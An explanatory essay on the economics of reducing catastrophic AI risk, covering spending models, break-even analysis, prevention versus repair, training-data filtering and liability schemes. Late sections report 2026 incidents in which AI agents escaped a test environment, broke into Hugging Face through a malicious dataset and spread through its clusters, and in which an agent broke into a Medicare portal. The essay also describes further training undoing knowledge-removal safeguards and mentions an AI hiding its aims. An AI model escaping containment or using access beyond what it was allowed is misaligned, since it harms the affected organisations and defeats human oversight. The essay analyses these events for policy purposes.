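In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to ask what share of national income should go toward making AI safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. The comparison shows that a rich country can bear such a cost, but Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

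The model has one representative person, who has income y and must divide it between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, there is a single chance δ(x) that everyone dies, and it falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the satisfaction from the rest of life if the person survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The best choice satisfies

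u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The formula applies Hand's rule to the last dollar spent on prevention. The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, times the value of surviving.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns the condition into one about shares. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then

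s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where v is the value of the remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones puts in deliberately cautious numbers. The remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the risk is 1%, and η is 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The result is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

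or about 1.8% of GDP. Of the three numbers, the 180 rests on decades of research and the 1% on the disputed estimates of AI risk. The 0.01 is Jones's guess.

In the full model, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any safety spending and that half of it can never be removed. Spending a full year's GDP would halve the removable part, and each further year's GDP would halve what remained of it. The period lasts ten years, and the model gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best level of spending under these assumptions in the March 2025 version, and how that level shifts when one of them changes.

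| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Statistical life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
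| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Making safety spending more effective can lower the best amount, from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money then does the job.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Allowing an initial risk of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7% and cut the share of runs with zero spending to 12.8%. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

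### When the model gives zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model, this happens when

u′(y) > −δ′(0) × βV

Jones simplifies the condition to

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. W is 0.6 at baseline. That comes from half of the 1% risk times about 120 years of consumption, the value of a remaining life after allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, and to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1%, and in both cases the best spending would be zero.

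The T in this condition looks like a mistake. Spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years buys ten times as much safety as doing so for one year, but it also costs ten times as much, and the model seems to include only one year's cost. In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only part of the removable risk. By Jones's own figure, removing all of it would be worth only 60% of a year's GDP.

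Counting all ten years of cost removes the T from the left side, which becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 (or 0.42 without Jones's approximation), so the best spending at baseline is zero. The rough estimate likewise falls from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18% over a ten-year period. Zero would be the best choice in more than three-quarters of the simulation runs instead of a third.

Large spending is still justified after the correction, but at higher levels of risk. With a ten-year period, counting the full cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's 15.8% is therefore correct for an initial risk of 10%, and the 8.3% is correct for 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. That survey's question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. Below a risk of about 2.4%, optimal spending in the model is zero. If people also care about one future generation, optimal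 spending is about 5% of GDP a year even at a risk of 1%.

Zero is still a strange answer for a danger that could kill everyone, and it results from the assumed link between spending and safety. American GDP is about $28 trillion a year, so under the baseline assumption the first billion dollars removes about a thousandth of one percent of the risk, and the hundredth billion removes almost as much. In a young field, the first billion would probably go to the most promising projects and remove much more.

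### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley assume that money goes a good deal further. They consider a package of American government measures over ten years against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It includes the development of better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine published estimates to put the risk at about 1.85% over the decade. Their calculation has five steps:

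1. The package costs less than $400 billion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
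5. If all the benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even when benefits to people outside the United States are excluded. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit, worth $517 billion. The benefits are over 20 times the cost if a life is valued at $11.8 million, the discount rate is 3%, and the package cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate of the reduction.

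Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. An argument that relies on the trillions of people who might one day live would also justify enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would reject a government that imposed those sacrifices. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley think this would reduce the risk almost as much as a policy based on concern for the distant future.

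This argument is a good answer to anyone who believes that spending to prevent catastrophes makes sense only for people with unusual views about future lives. It is weaker evidence that the package would work. The calculation doesn't directly use the 1.85% risk, since Hand's restated rule uses only the change in risk, and there is little support for a change of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This states the assumption clearly but gives no independent reason to believe it.

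The package's itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, of which up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, even though AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the underlying estimates. So the calculation is mostly about the value of preparing for pandemics.

### How much safety a dollar buys

The two analyses value lives similarly and differ most in their assumptions about how much risk a given sum removes. The table puts these assumptions on a common scale, together with the one in Kosonen's calculation about donations.

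| Assumption | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes |
|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 0.001% |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious figure | 0.01% |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred figure | 0.07% |
| Kosonen | 1% |

The highest figure is about 800 times the lowest. Part of that gap is expected, because Jones considers spending trillions while Kosonen considers the next billion, and the first money spent on a problem usually does the most good. But none of these figures is based on the observed effects of safety spending.

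Other estimates are also guesses and don't narrow the range. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems and research on safety. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the initial danger is high, and from 25% to 14% if it is lower. Cuts that large would justify almost any cost. At $10 million a life, an 11-point cut in the chance that everyone dies is worth about $360 trillion to Americans, which is 13 years of their GDP and more than any society could pay. These results depend on assumptions about how safety knowledge grows and how much danger it removes, so they are no better established than Jones's halving rule.

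People who have considered specific measures seem less hopeful. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports limited optimism among 24 American experts who assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. The larger Delphi study of 272 experts had more encouraging results for "pragmatic mitigations", but it did not estimate their cost, so nobody can use it to calculate a return on spending.

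Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that it was impossible to give the exact amount.

### Break-even analysis

When nobody knows how effective a measure is, an analyst can calculate how effective it would have to be. Break-even analysis turns Hand's rule around and solves for the cut in probability:

p₀ − p₁ = B ÷ L

The analyst then asks whether a reduction in risk of that size is believable. The calculation requires the cost of prevention and the size of the loss, but not an estimate of the initial risk.

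L for human extinction is $3.3 quadrillion if we count only the 330 million Americans and value each life at $10 million. A $10 billion research programme would therefore break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 330,000, or 0.0003 percentage points. If the initial risk is 5%, the programme has to eliminate about 1/16,500 of it. If the initial risk is one in a million, eliminating it entirely would not be enough to break even.

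To be worth spending, a billion dollars has to remove about 0.003% of a 1% risk. Jones's baseline assumption falls short of that, while Kosonen's figure and both of Shulman and Thornley's exceed it. They therefore disagree about whether to spend because they disagree about whether a billion dollars removes more or less risk than this. Even with their most cautious values, Shulman and Thornley's own package needs to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by only 0.062 percentage points to break even. Their assumption of 0.1 points leaves little room for error, but their preferred figure of 0.5 is about eight times what the package needs.

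In October 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report in which Brian Jackson and David Frelinger apply this reasoning to AI. They ask what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Jackson (2026) explains in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that they used cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as guides to what an AI failure might cost, from millions of dollars to billions or more.

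In 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair them by hand. The failure cost American firms an estimated $5 billion or more, and about $13 billion worldwide. Suppose an AI agent could cause a similar failure, and testing that might prevent it would cost American firms $50 million a year. The testing breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion failure by one percentage point. If such failures would otherwise happen about once a decade, the testing has to prevent one in ten of them. Engineers can debate whether it would, using records of past failures and of the faults that testing caught.

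Shulman and Thornley give a similar example for pandemics. One estimate puts the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this would mean preventing a fifth of them, which Shulman and Thornley think is easily achievable. This calculation is more reliable than their one for catastrophes that kill billions, because both the loss and the frequency are based on experience, and it supports much of the same spending.

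Break-even analysis is most useful when the answer is extreme. People who disagree about the risk can still agree to run a cheap test that has to prevent only one failure in 1,000 to break even, or to drop a measure that has to prevent nine in ten. For extinction, the break-even figure is so small that people may mistake it for an easy target, but no one could tell afterwards whether a programme had achieved a cut of 1 in 330,000. For smaller disasters, insurers could supply better loss figures through exercises like the one Carpenter proposes, but they could not say how much a research programme lowers the probability.

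### Several catastrophes at once

Robert Pindyck gave the example of 12 catastrophes, each worth 10% of GDP to avoid when considered separately. Avoiding all of them would then be worth 120% of GDP, which is more than society has. Ian Martin and Pindyck worked out the theory in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) and showed that a measure can pass a cost-benefit test on its own and still be a mistake once society has paid for others.

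For each catastrophe, let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up permanently to avoid it, if it were the only one on offer, and let τ be the share that avoiding it would actually cost. Taken alone, it is worth avoiding whenever w is greater than τ. For a set of catastrophes, with the utility curve that Jones uses, society should choose the set with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of w ÷ (1 − w)) × (the product of 1 − τ)

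Suppose society would give up 30% of its consumption to avoid any one of three catastrophes, and avoiding each costs 20%. Avoiding none scores 1. Avoiding one scores 1.43 × 0.8 = 1.14, avoiding two scores 1.86 × 0.64 = 1.19, and avoiding all three scores 2.29 × 0.51 = 1.17. Avoiding any one alone is worth the cost, but society should avoid only two. After paying for those, it has 64% of its original consumption, and giving up another fifth of that reduces welfare more than giving up the first fifth did. For the same reason, society would pay at most 56% of consumption to avoid all three, rather than the 90% obtained by adding their separate values.

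The effect depends on how much prevention costs. If avoiding each catastrophe were worth 0.3% of consumption and cost 0.2%, avoiding all three would be best, and assessing each one separately would give the right answer. Martin and Pindyck's result is therefore a serious problem for a proposal to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI risk alone, because preventing pandemics, nuclear war and climate change would draw on the same income. It hardly matters for a $10 billion programme, which is less than 0.04% of American GDP.

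Jones allows for other dangers only through the discount factor β, since someone who may die of another cause gains less from surviving AI. This adjustment is small if the other risks are small, and it leaves out the cost of measures against them, which drives Martin and Pindyck's result.

### Current spending on AI safety

Jones's 1% of American GDP is about $280 billion a year. Known public spending on AI safety is far smaller. Shulman and Thornley describe as a promising step a US National Science Foundation programme that awarded $20 million in grants for AI safety research in 2023. Jones's figure is 14,000 times that amount.

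Broader definitions give somewhat larger amounts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, about 6% of the foundation's annual AI funding goes to robustness, meaning work on systems that keep functioning under unusual or hostile conditions. Interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, gets about 2%, and so does fairness. Privacy has risen from 0.1% to about 5%. Only some of this work bears on catastrophes, and adding it to safety spending elsewhere would count some of it more than once. The AI companies probably spend far more on safety than the foundation does, but that spending is hard to separate from ordinary product development because some of the work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

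The missing total matters more for judging a figure like 1% of GDP than for deciding on the next billion dollars. Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI comes to about $1 billion a year. To be worthwhile, each year's spending has to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 3.3 million, and there are plausible uses for the money, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Spending 1% of GDP, or about $280 billion, would require far more trained researchers than the field has, and the return on each dollar would almost certainly fall. Estimates of what the first billion achieves therefore can't support a budget 280 times as large. A government that found the first few billion well spent would have to test the next increase separately, as the barge owner did with the night attendant.

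## Why repair can cost more than prevention, or be impossible

The owner of the *Anna C* could have hired no attendant at all and paid a salvage crew whenever a barge sank. People who say that prevention is cheaper than repair often compare only the two bills, but an attendant costs money every year and a salvage crew only after an accident. A fair comparison has to allow for how much the precaution lowers the chance of an accident. It also has to include damage that no repair can undo, such as the death of a deckhand. Prevention is cheaper when

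B < (p₀ − p₁) × (R + D)

where B is the cost of prevention, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the event without it and with it, R is the cost of repair, and D is the value of the damage that would remain after repair. This is Hand's rule with the loss split into two parts.

Suppose prevention costs $1 million and removes the risk completely, while repair costs $50 million.

| Chance of the event | Cost of prevention | Expected cost if repair fixes everything | Expected cost with $1,000 million of irreparable damage as well |
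|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | $2.5 million | $52.5 million |
| 1% | $1 million | $0.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 0.05% | $1 million | $0.025 million | $0.525 million |

Repair costs 50 times as much as prevention in every row. If repair could fix all the damage, prevention would be worth paying for only when the risk is above 2%. Including the irreparable damage lowers that threshold to about 1 in 1,050. The risk in the bottom row is lower still, so prevention isn't worth its cost there.

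Prevention can also be worthwhile when it costs more than repair. If prevention cost $60 million and the risk were 10%, the expected cost of doing nothing would be $105 million, nearly all of it from the irreparable damage. Comparing the cost of prevention with the cost of repair, as the slogan does, is therefore a poor guide to whether prevention is worthwhile.

R should include only repairs that are worth making. If fixing a flooded car would cost more than the car is worth, the owner scraps it and loses only its value. Assuming the most thorough repair possible therefore overstates the case for prevention.

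### Lowering the chance or the size of a loss

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished spending that makes a loss less likely ("self-protection") from spending that makes it smaller ("self-insurance"). These correspond to prevention and mitigation. The two can reduce the expected loss by the same amount and still leave people in very different positions.

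Suppose a company has $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $80 million of it. A $5 million precaution would lower the chance to 2%, while a $5 million backup system would lower the loss to $16 million. Each cuts the expected loss by $6.4 million. But if the accident happens anyway, the company has $15 million left with the precaution and $79 million with the backup, so a cautious company would choose the backup. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that, for this reason, people who dislike risk more don't always spend more on prevention. Their result weakens the argument that being cautious means spending more on prevention, but it doesn't affect that argument where nothing could make the loss smaller, as with extinction.

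The company should also judge the two measures together, because once it has the backup, the precaution saves only 8% of $16 million, or $1.28 million, and is no longer worth its $5 million cost.

Ehrlich and Becker also found that insurance can either weaken or strengthen prevention. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges every customer the same, the company gains nothing by being careful. If the premium falls with the risk, the $5 million precaution saves $6.4 million in premiums, so the company buys it. Proposals to make AI companies carry insurance depend on premiums that fall with the risk, so insurers must be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

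### Harm that nobody can undo

Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, is the clearest irreversible step in AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off, but once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) opens with a warning to this effect from the International AI Safety Report.

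Harm from releasing a model's weights can be irreversible and still be small. The harm the copies do can fall over the years as people patch software or improve their defences against the attacks the model makes possible. It can also rise if people find ways to get more out of the model. Open weights also bring benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model, and deciding not to publish can permanently lose some of them. The lack of a recall is a reason to put the harm in D instead of R, but its size still needs an estimate.

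The same goes for deaths, which no later payment can undo. The wage studies show that people accept some risk of death for higher pay, which is evidence against the view, held by some, that no finite sum could justify risking lives. At $10 million each, 100 deaths add $1 billion to D. The $10 million figure is harder to defend when the victims never agreed to the risk or gained anything from it, which would be true of most people killed in an AI catastrophe.

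### Filtering training data or removing knowledge later

*Deep Ignorance* compares prevention and repair fairly directly. O'Brien and colleagues wanted language models with little knowledge of biological weapons. Developers can either keep the relevant text out of the training data or train a model on everything and then suppress the dangerous knowledge.

Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data.
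2. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

The second stage used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version of the filter skips this stage and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which excluded about 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models on questions about laboratory methods and dangerous viruses, which serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge but don't contain any.

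Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering and later removal worked about equally well. The best removal method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing. It did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model couldn't see the alternative answers.

The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further, as anyone can do with public weights. In earlier experiments, a few hundred steps of extra training or fewer could undo removal done after the initial training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant biology text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the extra text was harmless Wikipedia material, so a user could undo the repair by accident. The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours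 on two processors, a small expense for someone seriously trying to build a weapon.

Later removal is inexpensive, so the advantage of filtering here is that it lasts. A developer who finds that removal has failed could start again with filtered data, but would have to repeat the whole training run. Filtering adds 0.83% to the computation used for training, so on average it saves at least as much computation as it uses if it lowers the chance of a full retraining by 0.83 percentage points. If a model's weights are already public, retraining would not change the existing copies. Removal is a much better option for a company that keeps its weights private, because it can monitor how people use the model and repeat the repair.

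However, filtering has a serious gap. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it. An AI agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking did stop models from using supplied passages, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood extra training and supplied passages at once. The researchers point out that a person with a search tool could find the passages without the model, which makes the gap less alarming for facts that are easy to look up.

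O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in their filtered models, but they left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous material. The tests therefore don't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to someone developing a vaccine.

Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skills that a developer can't remove without making the model much worse at one of its main uses. To lower the risk much further, the developer might have to make the model much less useful or keep the weights private, and either could make B far larger than 1% of the training cost.

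### The 2026 breaches and what they cost

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to run their own code on the company's servers, then spread through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. Staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and access tokens, and hired outside investigators. They also found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets. Although replacing a stolen password restores security, nobody can take back a copied dataset, so the breach involved both kinds of cost in the inequality.

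The disclosure doesn't give a cost for any of this. The only large figure in circulation is $100 million, the amount of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded from OpenAI so that the platform's users could build defences against future attacks (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). OpenAI had not agreed by late July. The sum is a bargaining position, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the cost of the repair.

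The Australian case offers even less evidence about the cost of repair, since no total appears to be public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or kept access. The response included several days of investigation and repair by the agency's security staff, a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies. Much of the spending went on reviewing AI policy, which is closer to preventing another breach than to repairing this one.

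Neither breach can therefore show that repair cost more than prevention would have, but we can still calculate a break-even figure. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state's complaint alleges company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose better isolation would have cost $20 million, an invented price, and prevented 80 such incidents. It would have paid for itself if the average incident caused at least $250,000 of harm. Harm on that scale seems plausible for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but many of the other incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

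### Damage that spreads before anyone notices

We can learn more about delay from the breaches. The Medicare portal's operators learned of the break-in 84 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI emailed them. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally at least 29 days before it sent the email, which then went unread for a day and a half. Agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the main attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

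Delay can make repair far more expensive when damage grows on its own. If a fault does $1,000 of damage at first and the total doubles every three days, it reaches about $1 million after 30 days. Catching the fault after 15 days would limit the damage to $32,000. Slow discovery is therefore a reason to improve monitoring, which may cost less than preventing every fault. At Hugging Face, for example, AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm, and AI agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

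Damage also doesn't always grow with delay. The Medicare agent seems to have left nothing running, so the 84-day delay probably added little direct harm, although another attacker could have used the same security hole in the meantime. Delay matters most for harms that spread by themselves, such as a virus, where even a good monitoring system may give too little time to respond.

The most severe events could also disable the people who would repair the damage. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid may cut off the phones and fuel supplies that repair crews depend on. Suppose repair normally costs $50 million, but in one case in ten the responders can't act and the damage reaches $1 billion. The average loss rises from $50 million to $145 million, and a $1 million precaution that removes the risk now breaks even at a probability of 0.7% instead of 2%. Stocks of spare parts and backup communications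 would lower that one-in-ten figure, so there is reason to prepare for repair as well as to invest in prevention.

Safeguards can also make repair harder, and the trouble they cause defenders counts among their drawbacks. When Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. The company doesn't consider this a case against safety filters, but it advises others to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

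### Companies that cannot pay

Even when repair is possible, the company that caused the harm may not have the money. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for harm afterwards with setting safety rules beforehand. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and it usually costs less to run because courts act only after harm. But if companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, regulation works better. Shavell concluded that society often needs both.

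A company that can't pay for all the damage from a disaster may have too little financial reason to prevent it. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model that might cause a disaster as costly as Covid-19 was to the United States, about $16 trillion. Extra testing would lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $16 billion to society but only $100 million to the company, which can't lose more than it has. If the testing costs $1 billion, the company will do better financially by skipping it.

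*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that no AI company is likely to be able to pay for a catastrophe comparable to events such as Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion. That seems too pessimistic for a loss the size of Katrina's, since the largest technology companies are worth trillions of dollars, although a company's value could collapse just when it had to raise the money. The argument holds for a loss of $16 trillion.

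Shavell's conditions don't clearly favour either regulation or liability for AI. The possible harms are too large for companies to pay for, which favours regulation, but the companies know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. The 24 American experts surveyed by Romanosky and colleagues also doubted that regulation would be feasible or desirable. They rated mandatory safety standards and audits among the least promising measures, and voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising.

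### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed the most developed scheme for making liability work before a catastrophe. Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that a developer failed to take reasonable care, which usually means that it skipped an established precaution. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this standard is too weak for AI because nobody yet knows which precautions are enough. He wants courts to apply strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they were careful, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

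Strict liability still fails if the harm would bankrupt the company or leave no courts to sue in. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes charging companies for near misses. In its main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The company pays that amount in punitive damages, divided equally among the victims, so each receives another $20 million.

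The $2 billion award is enough only if every deployment of such a system leads to a near miss and a lawsuit. If just one deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, companies would expect to pay a tenth of the harm they risked, so the award would have to be $20 billion. If one in 1,000 did, the award would have to be $2 trillion, more than most companies could pay. Weil acknowledges the problem, and says that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times what a company could insure. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the scheme probably fails for the worst risks. An AI system that hid its aims until it could do great damage would produce few near misses, so the scheme is weakest against one of the dangers that worry people most.

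Courts would also have to change their practice. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts could change the rules but prefers legislation, because the threat of punitive damages can influence companies only if they know the rules in advance.

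A harder objection is that juries would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation. But a jury that put the chance at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than this factor of 100, so a developer would have little idea how much it might have to pay.

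Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, worry that strict liability would slow innovation. AI developers capture only part of the benefit they create, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage valuable work. Weil proposes rewarding the benefits separately through grants, tax credits and prizes. That works in principle, but a government would have to direct the money to the right projects, and Weil concedes that people can reasonably dispute whether existing subsidies do so.

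The critics also fear that overconfident developers would ignore the threat of a lawsuit. To address this, Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous a model's abilities are. A developer who couldn't persuade an insurer or investors to cover the risk couldn't deploy the model. This is probably the most practical part of the plan, because it acts before any harm and doesn't depend on near misses. But it needs insurers who can price the risk, and an insurer can go bankrupt too.

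Friedman's alternative is to make the other AI companies pay whatever the company responsible for the harm can't. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, and so would have a reason to watch its rivals. A company might take more risks if others shared the bill, but Friedman would limit this by making it use up its own assets first. The proposed formula is weaker, because it would estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue, none of which a company can lower by being careful. The industry's combined wealth also wouldn't cover the largest losses.

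All these schemes also depend on someone discovering who caused the harm. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it, and OpenAI's announcement came five days later. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI had searched records of billions of agent runs and reported what it found. Lawsuits followed, though not from Hugging Face. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop further hacking by the company's agents, and OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

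California sued OpenAI in November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants the company to change its practices, give up the profits from them, repay money that people lost, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would total $2.5 billion. OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

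A company facing a possible $2 billion award for each near miss would have a strong reason to avoid the kind of record search OpenAI did. Weil's scheme would therefore need a large discount for companies that report their own incidents, and a heavier penalty for those that hide them.

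## What prevention has cost and saved in other fields

The AI breaches of 2026 left no usable figures for the cost of repair, but older fields have decades of records. Researchers in those fields usually report a benefit-cost ratio, the loss a measure avoids divided by its cost. A ratio of 6 to 1 means that each dollar spent avoids six dollars of loss. Any ratio above 1 to 1 satisfies the prevention-repair inequality, as long as the avoided loss includes irreparable damage.

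### Storms, floods and earthquakes

Some of the best-known benefit-cost ratios come from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), which covers American buildings and infrastructure. Three federal agencies and four private sponsors paid for the underlying study.

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the latest building codes | $1 billion a year | $13 billion a year | 11 to 1 |
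| Building beyond the code | $4 billion a year | $16 billion a year | 4 to 1 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | $520 billion | $2,200 billion | 4 to 1 |
| Upgrading utilities and transport (case studies) | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 4 to 1 |
| Federal grants since 1995 | $27 billion | $160 billion | 6 to 1 |

Strictly speaking, these measures are mitigation, because nobody can prevent a hurricane. But the decision is much the same as for prevention, because someone has to pay for them before knowing whether a storm will come.

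For the first row, the researchers compared a year's worth of new buildings under the 2018 codes with similar buildings under the rules of about 1990. The savings are long-term forecasts, so they depend on how long the buildings last and how heavily one discounts future savings. EESI, an American environmental policy group, notes that the 2018 version of the study assumed a building life of 75 years instead of 50. At a discount rate of 3%, the longer life adds about 15% to the benefit of a measure that saves the same amount every year. Raising the discount rate to 7%, the US government's standard rate, would have a larger effect, reducing a ratio of 4 to 1 to 1.9 to 1. The institute lists the choice of 7% among its open questions.

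Much of what the institute counts as savings is also not money. Federal grants against wind damage cost $13.6 billion and avoid $70 billion of loss, but $62 billion of that is the value placed on avoiding deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The remaining $8 billion is less than the grants cost, so they don't pay for themselves, though they may well be worth having. Hurricane rules in building codes do pay for themselves, because their 10 to 1 ratio of savings to cost comes entirely from property, insurance, living expenses and lost business.

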